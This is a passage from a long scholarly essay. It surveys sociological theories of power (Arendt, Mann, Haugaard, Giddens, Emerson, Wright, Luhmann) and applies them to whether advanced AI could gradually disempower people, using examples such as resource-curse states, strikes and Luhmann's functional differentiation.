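Read admires Arendt for explaining what makes power public, and for leaving room for individuals to distinguish themselves, which Parsons did not do. But he thinks that power in her theory is either present or absent and doesn't easily vary by degree. If he is right, her theory can describe a people losing all its power but not losing half of it.

This is somewhat unfair to Arendt. She called tyranny the least powerful form of government, wrote that the Soviet government's power was shrinking, and said that checks and balances can generate more power. These claims all treat power as a matter of degree, but she did not explain how to compare degrees of power. Her two books are also hard to reconcile on whether power depends on numbers. In *On Violence* she wrote that power always needs numbers. In *The Human Condition* she called it astonishingly independent of numbers,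 because a small, well-organised group can rule an empire. Presumably a group's size and organisation both matter, but she gave no way to tell whether 100 disciplined people have more power than 1,000 who barely cooperate.

Read's second objection is that Arendt's own examples don't fit her distinction between power and violence. Arendt called the two opposites and thought the phrase "non-violent power" redundant. Yet she credited the Vietnamese guerrillas with power because they were well organised, and they used violence very effectively. She also said that rulers turn to terror when they have lost power, but she described the secret police and its informers as the terror's "power basis". Arendt admitted that her categories seldom match watertight compartments in the real world. Read replies that she had built the compartments herself.

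Even if this objection is right, organised support and weapons are still different things, and a government can gain one while losing the other. So the man with robot soldiers has not acquired what his people lost, though he may have acquired something worse.

Read also objects that Arendt made public power seem to appear from nowhere, when it developed slowly out of older, harsher forms. She did discuss one of these, the rule of masters over slaves, and noted that it depended on the masters' solidarity because slaves always outnumbered their master. The commentator Arndt attributes to Arendt the general view that power over others depends on a group's more basic power to act. But if the masters' cooperation kept the slaves from acting for themselves, it created power for one group and destroyed it for another. To describe this, we have to ask both what people can do together and who controls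 whom.

### Collective power and the cage

Michael Mann distinguished collective from distributive power in *The Sources of Social Power* (1986). Collective power, an idea he took from Parsons, is the joint power people have over nature or over third parties. *Studying Power*, a page on the Who Rules America website, defines it as a group's capacity to realise its common goals. Distributive power is the control some people have over others, so one person's gain is another's loss. Domhoff (2012) argues in *An Invitation to a Four-Network Theory of Power* that collective power came first in human history and distributive power much later.

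In Mann's account of the first states, which arose in Mesopotamia, Egypt and elsewhere from around 3000 BC, the two changed together. As Read describes it, the new states could do far more than any earlier society, but most people were worse off. They were in what Mann called a cage, tied to a particular territory and particular rulers because they could no longer escape. In a chapter of the same book, *A comparative analysis of the emergence of stratification, states, and multi-power-actor civilizations*, Mann asked whether river-silt soils and irrigation, which he thought had caged the Mesopotamians, had the same effect elsewhere.

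Suppose 200 households in a river valley each have 300 working days a year and decide for themselves how to use them. A headman can't get much done, because anyone who dislikes his orders can move upstream. Then the irrigated fields become too valuable to leave, and a temple begins to demand 100 days a year from each household.

| | Before the temple | Under the temple |
|---|---|---|
| Days the households control | 60,000 | 40,000 |
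| Days the temple controls | 0 | 20,000 |
| All working days | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| Largest possible joint project | A ditch | A canal and a city wall |

The temple gained exactly as many working days as the households lost, so the change is constant-sum by that measure. It is variable-sum in what the valley's people can accomplish, because 20,000 days of work under one direction can produce a canal, which 200 households working separately could not. The valley's people can now accomplish more in total, although most of them have a smaller share of control.

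Mann's reconstruction was speculative, and later research has complicated it. The political scientist James C. Scott, in *Against the Grain* (2017), reports that people settled long before states existed, and that the first towns usually arose from the abundance of wetlands rather than from irrigation. So irrigation alone probably didn't close the cage. Scott also argues that people often escaped, and that early rulers worked hard to keep them in. The economic historian Robert Allen (2025), in *The Third Check*, finds that a food surplus was necessary for cities but not sufficient. Foragers and hoe cultivators, not city rulers, had developed the seed and the plough that made the surplus possible. Rulers may therefore have captured some collective power that already existed, as well as creating more.

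The total can also fall while most people gain control over their own lives. When an early state collapsed, it could no longer maintain its canals or walls, but Scott suspects that many of its subjects were better off without its taxes and forced labour. If the temple in the example fell, the valley would lose its largest projects, but each household would recover 100 days. A fall in humanity's collective power is therefore not always bad for most people.

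### Losers who can win next time

Under some rules, the loser of a conflict keeps the ability to compete. Mark Haugaard argued in *Democracy, political power, and authority* (2010) that democracy works this way, and he called it "repeat play." For repeat play to work, the rules must be impartial, treat the players as equals, and keep spheres of life separate, so that, for example, winning an election doesn't mean winning control of the courts.

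His conclusion that democracy increases the system's total power doesn't follow from taking turns alone. If two parties compete for ten terms of office, the total is ten whether one party takes them all by force or each wins five. The increase has to come from what people can do because they aren't fighting. The winners can govern without an army to hold the losers down, and the losers can still publish, organise and recruit.

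The winners of an election still have power over the losers, who must obey laws they voted against. Other theorists had limited the power people create by acting together to power-to and "power with", but Haugaard (2015), in *Concerted Power Over*, argued that it also includes power over others. A defeated party that accepts the count both cooperates with its opponents, which is the side of the relationship Arendt described, and submits to them, which is the side Mills described.

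Read thinks Haugaard's argument fails when the same people always lose, as happened in Northern Ireland. From 1921 to 1972, one unionist party, which wanted to stay in the United Kingdom, formed every government there. The mostly Catholic nationalist minority could vote and stand for election but had no realistic chance of governing. For them, elections were closer to Mann's cage than to Haugaard's repeated game, because others always directed the state they belonged to. After civil rights protests and growing violence, the British government suspended the regional parliament in 1972. The unionists lost their government without the nationalists gaining one, though much of the power went to London.

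Northern Ireland's 1998 peace agreement required the two sides to govern jointly, which in practice lets either bring the government down. This protects a minority from losing permanently, but it risks the stalemate that Arendt warned about. The joint government collapsed in January 2017 and was not restored for three years. In 2018 the courts ruled that a senior civil servant could not approve a waste incinerator without a minister. For several months, until the British parliament changed the law, neither the parties nor the officials could take a decision that an elected minister would once have taken, so both sides had lost power without anyone in Belfast or London gaining it.

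### When people no longer need one another

Arendt wrote about robot soldiers, not AI in general, so applying her theory to AI is an inference. Kulveit and colleagues emphasise that states and firms may stop needing people. Arendt's theory suggests that people could also lose power because they stop needing one another.

Suppose 200 farmers share a river and meet every month to divide the water. They often quarrel, but through these meetings they have also repaired a bridge and stopped a mining company from polluting the river. Then they adopt an AI system that divides the water more fairly than they ever did, and the meetings end because nobody sees a reason to go. When another mining company arrives ten years later, the farmers hardly know one another and have lost the ability to resist it. The AI system has not gained that ability and never sought power. The company will benefit from the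 farmers' weakness but did not cause it.

A follower of Mills would ask who can change the system's rules. If its supplier can, the supplier has gained power over the water, which the farmers used to control together. But the farmers have also lost their ability to repair bridges or stop mines, which the supplier did not gain. If nobody can change the rules, a farmer with a complaint about her share faces what Arendt called rule by Nobody. In either case the farmers may be richer than before, but Arendt thought that riches could not make up for a loss of power.

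On her theory, the farmers should at least be able to recover their power more easily than if someone had taken it. Nobody has to give it back, and they only need to start acting together again, though people who have never had to cooperate may find it hard to begin. AI might even help, by connecting neighbours who have the same complaint or translating between people who share no language. Whether AI mostly separates people or brings them together depends on how they use it, which her theory does not predict.

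Recovery would be more dangerous if a ruler did have robot soldiers. Arendt thought a ruler could defeat mass nonviolent resistance only by slaughter, which would deprive him of what he wanted, "since nobody can rule over dead men". A ruler whose machines did all the work might care less about having living subjects.

Mann's distinction adds the possibility that AI greatly increases what a society can do while most people have less say in what it does. They might also find it hard to leave if they depended on the same systems for everything they needed.

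Haugaard's argument would also weaken. Parties that win elections have reason to respect the rules because they may lose next time, and because holding their opponents down by force is expensive. A government with AI police might worry less about both. If it bent the rules enough to keep winning, its opponents would always lose, even though elections continued. There would be a human winner, but total power could still fall because the losers would no longer have any reason to cooperate.

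## Giddens on the leverage of subordinates, and what happens when their labour is not needed

Anthony Giddens thought that every form of dependence gives subordinates some influence over their superiors, so on his theory even a government with AI police could never be entirely free of the people it governs. In 1968 he criticised Parsons for losing sight of the fact that people exercise power over others, whose interests may conflict with theirs. His own account of power, in *The Constitution of Society* (1984), starts from what it takes to act at all.

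### Power as the capacity to make a difference

Giddens argues that anyone who acts could have acted otherwise. An agent can intervene in the world or hold back, and what happens depends on which they do. Everyone who acts therefore has some power, which he called "transformative capacity". People can also do things without intending to. If a practical joker tilts a cup on its saucer and the next person to pick it up spills the coffee, Giddens says that person did the spilling, even though only the joker wanted it to happen.

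This definition is much wider than Mills's, in which the powerful are those who can realise their will. It also differs from Parsons's, in which power belongs above all to a society. Giddens thought each described one side of the same thing, since people act with resources their society provides, and using those resources keeps the society going.

He also separated power from the resources people use to exercise it, such as a budget, a field or an official post. In *Structuration Theory, Empirical Research and Social Critique*, an extract from the same book, he describes power struggles as attempts to divide up the resources that give some people control over others. So a struggle can be constant-sum in resources without being constant-sum in power. In a village with 100 fields, one family can gain a field only if another loses it, but if everyone learns to irrigate, all the families can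 do more with their fields.

This is why Giddens was dissatisfied with Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz, who had argued that power also works by keeping issues from coming to a decision. He agreed that power has two faces, namely people's ability to get the decisions they favour and the bias built into institutions. But he thought they had kept a zero-sum conception, because both faces concern one group's interests prevailing over another's. In his view, using power has no necessary connection with such interests. His objection shows that nothing in the idea of power fixes its total, but not that the total ever changes. Giddens also offered no way of adding power up.

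His definition allows for results that nobody controls. He borrows an illustration in which coins of two kinds lie at random on a chessboard, and each coin moves until at least half its neighbours are of its own kind. The rule requires only half, yet the board ends up almost completely segregated. Giddens calls the outcome "everyone's doing and no one's". Every move makes a difference, so by his definition everyone has power, but nobody has the power to choose the pattern. Firms that replace their staff one at a time could change an economy in the same way.

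### Having no choice and making no difference

Giddens argued that people who say they had no choice may still have acted. A man who takes a dangerous job because his children are hungry is acting, and he could still refuse, however bad his alternatives are. Someone who blinks at a sudden movement is only reacting. Giddens thought many social theorists had missed this distinction and treated social constraints like forces of nature.

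But Giddens added that an agent who can no longer make any difference stops being an agent. This differs from having no choice, and either can happen without the other. The man with the dangerous job has almost no choice, yet the mine can't run without him. A citizen living on a generous state income might choose freely among thousands of films, hobbies and towns, yet none of her choices would affect what the economy produced or what the state did.

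She would still be an agent in Giddens's sense, because she would make a difference to her friends and family. So in his terms, gradual disempowerment would reduce the range of things people can affect long before it ended their agency. He gave no measure of that range, and because his theory grants power to everyone who acts, it is poorly suited to detecting how much power people have lost.

### Why dependence has to run both ways

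Giddens wrote that "all forms of dependence offer some resources" with which subordinates can influence their superiors, a claim he called the dialectic of control. Taken literally, this can't be right. A village downstream of a dam depends on the dam's operator for water, but if the operator needs nothing from the villagers, their dependence gives them no influence over when the water comes.

The claim becomes plausible when the superior also depends on the subordinate. Giddens had already written in the 1970s that even the most autonomous agent is to some degree dependent, and he was describing lasting relationships in which each side regularly needs something from the other. A landlord needs rent, a general needs soldiers who will advance, and a prison governor needs prisoners who will mostly go back to their cells, and in each case the subordinates can refuse.

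The American sociologist Richard Emerson had expressed the two-way relation as a formula in *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962):

power of A over B = dependence of B on A

B's dependence on A increases with how much B wants what A controls, and decreases with how easily B can get it elsewhere. Each side's dependence is measured separately, so both can rise or fall together. The table applies the formula to an employer who replaces workers with AI, using invented units.

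| Situation | Workers' power over employer | Employer's power over workers | AI suppliers' power over employer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 5 | 8 | 0 | 13 |
| One supplier of AI | 0 | 8 | 5 | 13 |
| Many competing suppliers | 0 | 8 | 1 | 9 |

The employer needs the work done just as much in every case. If only one company can supply the AI, it can threaten to cut the employer off, as the workers once could, so the workers' leverage has moved to the supplier. If many companies can supply it, the employer can switch, and most of the workers' leverage has disappeared without anyone gaining it. So whether anyone gains what workers lose depends partly on how concentrated the supply of AI is.

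Baldwin's objection that power has no common unit applies to the totals, but the comparison doesn't depend on them. It requires only that the employer could not easily do without its workers before and can easily do without any single supplier now. In the third row, the employer has gained power-to, because it can now run the factory whether or not its workers agree, but here too it has gained no power over them.

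Giddens partly allowed for such cases. He held that the dialectic of control always operates in power struggles, but also that the use subordinates can make of their resources "differs very substantially" between settings. This implies that subordinates always have some influence, but that it can be tiny.

### The labour contract and the strike

A labour contract normally fixes hours and pay, but it can't specify every movement or moment of attention. The employer buys the right to direct someone's time and still has to get the work done. In 1982 Giddens applied the dialectic of control to this relationship, disputing Harry Braverman's *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974). Braverman had described how managers took skill and control away from workers, and Giddens thought he underestimated what workers knew and how capably they resisted.

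In 1911, moulders at the Watertown Arsenal in Massachusetts walked out when an expert began timing them with a stopwatch. Congress held hearings and later forbade the use of army funds for such studies. The French sociologist Michel Crozier found a quieter kind of leverage in state tobacco factories, where rules covered almost everything except machine breakdowns. Only the maintenance men could repair the machines, so they had influence far above their rank.

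Strikers use the same dependence collectively, which works only if the employer can't wait them out. In August 1981 American air traffic controllers struck illegally, and President Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 of them. Their skill was rare, but they had misjudged how long the government could do without them. Supervisors, colleagues who stayed at work and military controllers kept enough flights in the air for the government to outlast the strike.

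Workers supervised by software still have some of this leverage. *Conflict and control in the contemporary workplace* (2022) discusses evidence that they respond to algorithmic control by holding back their output, as factory workers long have, and that managers still seek their consent as well as control. But a worker replaced by software no longer has labour to withhold.

### Exploiters and oppressors

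The American sociologist Erik Olin Wright explained why it matters whether the powerful need the people beneath them. In *Marxist class analysis*, he defines exploitation by three conditions. The exploiters are better off because the exploited are worse off, they do this by shutting the exploited out of productive resources such as land, and they take the fruits of the exploited people's labour. If only the first two conditions hold, he calls the relation non-exploitative oppression.

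Wright's example is how European settlers treated indigenous people in North America and South Africa. The settlers took the land in both places, but in South Africa they relied on indigenous people as tenants, farm labourers and later miners. They did not rely on indigenous labour in North America, and Wright argues that this made genocide a possible response to resistance there. He recalls the abhorrent saying that the only good Indian was a dead one, and notes that nobody says this about workers, whom employers may want to be obedient but need alive.

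Exploitation therefore gives its victims power. Wright reasons that workers always control some of their own effort, "because human beings are conscious agents, not robots". Employers have to pay for supervision, and it is often cheaper to win loyalty with promotions or better conditions than to rely on threats. An oppressor who needs no labour has much less reason to seek anyone's consent.

The Native nations around the Great Lakes also went from being needed to not being needed. For much of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, the French and British relied on them as suppliers of fur and as allies against each other, and gave presents and negotiated to keep their support. After the War of 1812, the United States no longer faced a European rival there, and the fur trade mattered less. The Great Lakes nations lost much of their bargaining power within a generation, and the American government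 soon began removing many of them from their land. Military defeats in those years were also part of the cause, but once the nations were no longer needed, they had little to offer in exchange for better terms.

Peschanski (2012), in *Exploitation and Oppression in Erik Olin Wright's Social Theory*, objects that people who seem superfluous can still matter to exploiters. He draws on Marx, who argued that capitalism continually produces a surplus of unemployed workers, whose availability helps employers hold wages down. This is a good point about an economy in which AI has taken only some people's jobs, but it depends on people still earning wages. It also explains why employers might find the unemployed useful, but not how the unemployed would have any power.

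### States that no longer need their citizens

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, apply similar reasoning to governments and companies. They argue that powerful organisations look after ordinary people because people bring in money, as taxpayers or employees, and can threaten an organisation's hold on power, by voting or revolt. A government that taxes earnings gains from schools, roads and honest courts because these make citizens more productive. If AI does the work, that return disappears. Drago and Laine expect parents to go on wanting human teachers, but doubt that states would still have a reason to fund the schools.

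They draw a comparison with states that rely on revenue from oil or minerals. Such states can raise money without developing their population, and many have neglected it. The political philosopher Wiens (2013) models bargaining between state and citizens and similarly concludes that resource revenue can make a government less responsive to citizens, because it has less need to collect money from them.

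Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil because oil runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries, and because oil states still need human soldiers and officials. They would take it as a sign that the curse is taking hold if governments started to draw as large a share of their revenue from AI companies as oil states draw from oil. Oil provides about 30% of Norway's government revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's, while corporate taxes made up 11.5% of the average rich country's in 2022.

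The evidence from resource states is more mixed than the name "curse" implies. Drago and Laine cite the Democratic Republic of Congo, which has minerals worth $24 trillion and where about 73% of people live on less than $2.15 a day. But those minerals are still in the ground, so the government can't live on them. War and decades of misrule explain much of the poverty. Oman and Equatorial Guinea make a better comparison. Both were very poor around 1970, had autocratic rulers, and later received a little over $8,000 per person a year from resources. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109.

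Ross (2015), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, reviewed hundreds of studies and concluded that oil tends to keep authoritarian governments in power, increase some kinds of corruption and help start violent conflicts in poorer countries. This is a narrower claim than that oil turns democracies into dictatorships. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, attribute the apparent worldwide pattern to particular events in the Middle East and North Africa. In 2011, the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo compared countries with their own past and found no general tendency for oil to make them less democratic.

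Norway is the best-known exception. Its oil fund holds more than 300,000 dollars for each citizen, and the country is still a stable democracy. Drago and Laine attribute this to the strong institutions Norway had before it found oil, and they doubt that many countries could do the same. But Norway is a weak test of what happens when a state no longer needs its people, because most Norwegians work outside the oil industry and the government still gets most of its revenue from other sources.

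A commenter on the forum LessWrong, replying to *The Intelligence Curse*, raised a different objection, that advanced AI, unlike oil, might be a powerful actor with its own aims. The essays' reply was that AI would create similar incentives whether or not it behaved like a resource. The objection matters for who gains power. In Drago and Laine's main scenario the winners are human, at least at first, because AI companies collect payments from the whole economy and governments tax those companies. This is closer to Mills's picture than to one in which power vanishes.

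### What people could still withhold

People have sources of leverage besides their work, including their votes. Few retired people work, yet they are among the voters politicians most fear to offend. In every year but one since 2011, British governments have raised the state pension by the highest of inflation, earnings growth and 2.5%. This is encouraging evidence that votes can protect people who don't work, but it is limited because pensioners live among workers who expect to retire themselves, and the government needs those workers' taxes. A vote also has force only if officials, judges and soldiers insist that a losing government leaves office. If machines did these jobs, the security of the vote would depend on the instructions the machines followed.

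Customers can hurt a firm that depends on their spending by boycotting it. In 1955 and 1956, Black residents of Montgomery, Alabama, who made up most of the city's bus passengers, refused to ride for more than a year. The bus company lost a lot of money, though it took a court ruling to end segregation on the buses. Drago and Laine think much of an automated economy could end up serving companies, states and a few rich owners, who buy land, energy and computing power from one another. People living on a state payment could boycott only the part of the economy that still sold to them, and the state could reduce the payment.

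Subordinates can also refuse to treat their rulers as legitimate. This can work for people with hardly any other resources. Imprisoned British suffragettes, who had no vote, went on hunger strike from 1909. The government force-fed them, and in 1913 passed a law to release those who were dangerously weak and arrest them again later, because it feared the outcry if one died in custody. Their power came from the government's need for public approval, and a ruler without that need could let the prisoners starve.

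Disruption is the source of leverage that depends least on being useful, and Oman is the best evidence for it. *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog 2024) argues that rulers of oil states use welfare to buy off the population when subversive movements threaten them, and tests this on oil-rich and oil-poor states around the world. After a rebellion broke out in Oman's southern region of Dhofar, Sultan Qaboos, who overthrew his father in 1970, expanded public services while his army fought the rebels with British and Iranian help. So rulers who needed hardly any of their subjects' labour still had to bargain with them.

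Drago and Laine have three doubts about relying on this. The state would still have no economic reason to care about its people, a ruler who had bought off a rebellion could return to repression later, and AI could help governments detect threats early and defeat them with drones. The third is the most serious, because the first two already applied to Oman, where public services kept improving for decades. Governments also commonly respond to unrest with repression. Those that depend on oil imprison, torture and kill their citizens more than others do, perhaps because they lose less revenue by doing so.

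Cordella and Onder (2020), in *Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence*, show that sharing a large part of oil wealth can prevent conflict, while sharing a small part can trigger it, and that direct payments to people prevent it best. A small payment may help people to fight without giving them enough to make peace attractive. A government that shared only a little of the profits from AI might therefore be less safe than one that shared a lot.

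Physical force is a special case of disruption. It once gave ordinary men a great deal of influence, because states that fought with mass armies needed their cooperation. In 1918 Britain gave the vote to nearly all adult men, many of whom had been fighting without it. Arendt's robot soldiers would remove this kind of leverage. Armed civilians might still be able to damage data centres and power lines, but they could not easily hold territory against an army that never tired or changed sides.

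Unlike workers, owners can have an income without anyone needing them. That income is safe only if a court will enforce their right to it. Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut the payment by about half to help close a budget gap, and the state's highest court upheld the cut in 2017. Alaskans could at least vote him out, and he lost office in 2018. Private shares have stronger legal protection than a dividend that politicians set each year, but a state that no longer feared its citizens could tax or seize shares too.

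### Whether labour's leverage is already falling

Labour's share of national income is a rough guide to workers' bargaining power. The International Labour Organization estimated in 2024 that it had fallen worldwide from about 54% in 2004 to about 52%. In the United States, labour's share of business output was about 54% in the third quarter of 2025, according to official figures, the lowest since records began in 1947. But most of the American fall happened before 2015, when AI replaced few workers, and economists have blamed it on foreign competition, weaker unions and the growth of dominant companies. Because this measure is a share, it can only show a transfer, in this case to the owners of capital.

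Strikes show that some workers could still bargain over AI. Hollywood writers struck for 148 days in 2023 and won a contract under which studios could not count AI's output as a writer's work or force writers to use it. American dockworkers shut East and Gulf Coast ports for three days in October 2024, and their next contract limited automation. Video game performers struck for most of a year before winning rules in 2025 on digital copies of their voices and movements.

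In all three cases the employers still needed the strikers. Studios had no AI that could write a series unaided in 2023, and nobody could unload the ships without the dockworkers. The unions used this leverage to win limits on the technology that might take it away. Such contracts usually last a few years, so the unions have to win these limits again each time, from employers who may need them less.

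## Luhmann on power in a society without a centre

The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann thought that power is not a thing anyone can have, so when people lose the leverage that their labour gave them, it is a mistake to ask who has it now. He also denied that the total amount of power is fixed, and that modern society has a centre from which anyone could direct it. If he was right, humans can't lose control of society to AI, because they never had it. But his theory also supports a more worrying conclusion, that society has always needed human minds and might stop needing them.

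### Power without a possessor

Luhmann had studied with Parsons and kept his idea that power is a generalized medium like money. In his 1975 book on power, translated in *Trust and Power* (Luhmann 2017), he used the idea to explain why people so often accept choices that others have made. When an inspector orders a restaurant to close its kitchen for a week, the owner gains nothing and could refuse, yet she normally cancels her bookings and sends the cooks home. She treats the inspector's decision as a settled premise of her own decisions. For Luhmann, power is the medium of communication that makes such acceptance likely.

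According to *Power (Macht)*, an entry in the glossary *Unlocking Luhmann*, power requires both sides to be free. The inspector could have given a warning instead, and the owner could ignore him. He backs his order with a sanction that neither of them wants, a court case. If closing costs her 5,000 euros and a case would cost her 40,000, she is better off closing. The inspector would also rather avoid a case, which would take weeks of his time, but she has more to fear from it, and this difference gives his order its force. If a week's closure would ruin her, she might prefer to go to court, and he would have to start a case or back down.

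The glossary's example of failure is the Gulf War. Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990 and ignored a United Nations ultimatum to withdraw, and a coalition led by the United States then drove its army out. On Luhmann's account, the United Nations would have had power over Iraq only if Iraq had obeyed, so the war showed that it had none, although the coalition won. Luhmann separates power from force because force saves its user so little effort. Mile (2021), in *How to Conceptualise Power?*, explains that people who coerce someone must take on the whole burden of deciding. Police officers who carry a protester out of a building must choose every step for her, whereas one officer can empty the building if people leave when he tells them to.

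Like Luhmann, Arendt distinguished power from violence, but she thought that power needs people's support and he did not. His concept covers grudging obedience, so an owner who despises the inspector but closes her kitchen anyway is still subject to power.

Luhmann's claim that nobody possesses power follows from how an inspector's order to close a restaurant kitchen works. The order depends on what the owner expects of the courts and the police, and on what the inspector expects of her. People also judge who is powerful from signs such as rank, past victories and contracts. If restaurant owners learn that the courts have stopped hearing the inspectorate's cases, the inspector's orders immediately lose their effect. The owners gain some freedom, but they can't give orders to the inspector, and nobody else gains the ability to close kitchens. Luhmann came to reject the vocabulary of having,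 giving and taking power. Mile notes that someone who sends a message still has it afterwards, unlike someone who hands over a coin.

Luhmann did not count rewards as power, because an offer of payment already works through money. But a reward that people have come to rely on can become a threat. An employer who pays a monthly salary can make staff obey by mentioning dismissal. If AI took people's jobs and they lived on a payment from the state, officials could likewise threaten to stop it. The officials would have power over these citizens in Luhmann's sense only as long as they wanted something from them.

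### His case against the fixed total

Luhmann wrote *Macht im System* in the late 1960s, and it was published after his death (Luhmann 2013). In it he collected definitions of power from Hobbes, Weber, Dahl, Emerson and others, and looked for assumptions they shared. He called these assumptions the classical theory of power and objected to almost all of them.

The classical theorists treat power as a cause. If a ministry orders a factory to fit a filter and the factory does so, they say that the order was the cause. But the price of filters, an engineer's advice, angry neighbours and countless other factors also contributed. Observers choose which cause to single out, and Luhmann thought that people tend to see power where they expect to find it. They therefore risk crediting ministers with results that would have happened without them.

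These theorists also assume that people's future actions are already settled, so that power consists in changing them. Luhmann pointed out that much influence works on undecided people. If the factory's owner has not made up her mind, there is no fact about what she would otherwise have done. Luhmann raised similar doubts about treating needs as given and conflict as the normal case.

The last two assumptions are that power is a good that someone can own and that it exists within a closed system. In a closed system, the total amount of power stays constant and power runs down a single hierarchy, so anyone who commands the commander also commands the troops. Luhmann noted that theorists mostly left this assumption unspoken. In practice, control often doesn't pass down the hierarchy this way. A health minister, for example, may be able to dismiss the head of a hospital but not tell its surgeons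 how to operate.

Luhmann argued against the idea that the total amount of power is fixed, using the common complaint that officials grow stronger at parliament's expense. Suppose a parliament creates a food agency with 500 inspectors. The agency can issue orders that nobody could issue before. Parliament can now pass food laws that change what happens in kitchens, and it can summon the agency's director when they don't. Each has gained power because of the other. Parliament may still lose power if the agency becomes so expert that members can't judge its advice, but one would have to show that separately.

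Luhmann made the same argument about superiors and subordinates, who can both gain power over each other when they interact more. The table uses invented figures for a manager and her team over a year.

| | Manager's requests that the team follows | Team's proposals that the manager follows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two meetings a year | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Weekly meetings | 40 | 25 | 65 |

Some evidence supports Luhmann. From the 1950s, the American psychologist Arnold Tannenbaum and his colleagues asked members of companies, unions and voluntary associations how much influence each level of their organisation had. The reported total varied, and in several of these studies members of the more effective branches reported more influence both at the top and at the bottom. But these were impressions, and people in a successful branch may feel better about everything, including their own influence.

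A theorist can treat power as a cause and still allow the total amount of power to vary. Luhmann lists Emerson's definition among the classical ones, yet Emerson's formula lets each side's power over the other rise at the same time. Luhmann therefore overstated one part of his case, since he thought that the classical assumptions support one another and that an objection to one applies to all.

On Luhmann's account, the total amount of power can also fall. He kept Parsons's words "inflation" and "deflation" but moved their meaning closer to everyday command. Power inflates when superiors demand things that people can't do, and it deflates when superiors use it so narrowly that they must keep resorting to force or give up. A teacher who sends a pupil out every few minutes is losing the ability to run the class by speaking, and the pupils don't gain that ability.

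### No apex and no centre

In medieval society, one ranking covered most of life, with rulers at the top. A duke outranked a merchant in court, at church and in the street. Luhmann thought that modern societies had replaced this order with functional differentiation, in which systems such as law, the economy, science and politics each deal with one kind of question, using a pair of values he called a code. Courts ask whether something is legal or illegal, scientists whether it is true or untrue, and buyers and sellers whether someone pays. In modern politics the pair is government and opposition. In *Political Theory in the Welfare State* (1981) he concluded that such a society has neither an apex nor a centre. Politics is one system among others, and politicians can't speak or act for the whole.

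Berlin's rent cap shows what he meant. In 2020 the city's government froze most rents and later ordered landlords to reduce some of them. Many landlords responded by selling flats or leaving them off the rental market, and the number of capped flats advertised for rent fell sharply. In April 2021 Germany's constitutional court declared the law void because the federal parliament had already regulated rents, which left the city no authority to pass it. Many tenants had to pay back what they had saved. Politicians, landlords and judges each dealt with rents in their own terms, and nobody could settle the matter for all of them. But the federal parliament could have imposed a cap itself, which suggests that politics was less confined than the example first implies.

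Luhmann did not think governments had become weak. The *Translators' Introduction* to his essays in *The Differentiation of Society* calls that idea absurd, and explains why he thought a society without a centre had advantages. A crisis in one system is less likely to spread to the others, and people gain freedom when officials are indifferent to most of their lives. A peasant who owes tax in money, for example, can earn it as he likes, while one who owes his lord labour has to work under supervision.

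Luhmann found no top even within politics. Voters choose a parliament, parliament instructs officials, and officials issue decisions that bind the voters. Influence also runs the other way, because officials draft the bills that parliament passes, parties decide what choices voters get, and interest groups press officials directly. Any of these groups can look like the ruler or the ruled, depending on where an observer starts tracing the influence.

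In Luhmann's theory, people are not parts of society. Social systems consist of communications, and individuals belong to their environment, as air does to a body's. A patient's pain plays no role in medicine until somebody mentions it or a doctor notices it. Christian Morgner and Michael King, who edited *Trust and Power*, reject the common charge that this makes Luhmann an enemy of humanity. They stress that on his account social systems could not exist without people, although no individual or group determines how a conversation, a market or a body of law will develop. Luhmann also thought that the separation protects people. He remarked that the insane asylum is the only modern institution that encloses adults completely, and that it is a poor model for a state.

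### Whether humanity ever steered

Anyone who accepts Luhmann's account can answer the gradual disempowerment argument by saying that humans are not about to lose control of their society, because nobody has controlled it for centuries. On this view, Arendt's "rule by Nobody" would be the normal condition of modern life, not a result of AI. Kulveit and colleagues partly agree, since they too think that nobody controls modern societies outright.

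The puzzle about fixed totals depends on adding up the power of all people and human groups, but Luhmann would have objected to treating the sum as something humanity has. In *Die Politik der Gesellschaft* (Luhmann 2000), he wrote that "humanity" traditionally named a species and remained an idea, while people lived in separate communities. Humanity has no parliament or bank account, and it can't accept or refuse an order. On this view, there is no "humans as a whole" that could lose power, and the only sensible questions are about particular people in particular systems.

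Luhmann's account is a useful correction to anyone who imagines that humanity as a whole controls society, but it doesn't show that humanity has nothing to lose. No one controls the English language, and the few who try to direct it usually fail, but its speakers shape it all the time through what they find useful, funny or too hard to say. If machines came to produce nearly all English and mostly addressed it to other machines, the language might drift in directions that suited none of its human speakers. People would have lost a real influence over English, even though none of them had ever had the power to decide how it changed.

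The same could happen to the economy and the law. Nobody directs prices, but they respond to what people want and can afford. Judges don't take orders from the public, but they hear cases because people complain. Luhmann's argument that humanity never steered society is compatible with this responsiveness, which is mostly what Kulveit and colleagues worry about losing.

### Whether society still needs human minds

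Luhmann's theory gives a reason to think that people have mattered up to now even without steering society. He held that communication takes place only when someone understands that another has said something. Social systems therefore depend constantly on minds, even though minds are not parts of them, because an order that nobody notices is not yet an order. This dependence gives people a kind of veto, since a law that citizens can't make sense of, or a product that no one wants, fails.

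The Italian sociologist Elena Esposito, who studied with Luhmann, has examined how algorithms affect this arrangement. In *Artificial Communication* (2022) she argues that what matters about algorithms is whether people can communicate with them, not whether they are intelligent. On her account, programmers made rapid progress once they stopped trying to reproduce human reasoning. Someone who uses a search engine can learn something new and surprising that no one at the company had in mind. The engine can find it because it ranks pages partly by the links that millions of people have made for their own purposes. Esposito describes such algorithms as parasitic on what users contribute.

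This kind of communication is new, but people still supply the material and other people understand the result. Chatbots that learned from human writing and answer human readers fit her description fairly well, but AI agents that deal with one another do not. If a supermarket's purchasing agent agrees a price with a dairy's sales agent and the payment goes through, one more transaction has taken place in the economy, and possibly nobody will ever read the exchange. In 1997, Luhmann left open how far computers might take over the role of consciousness in society.

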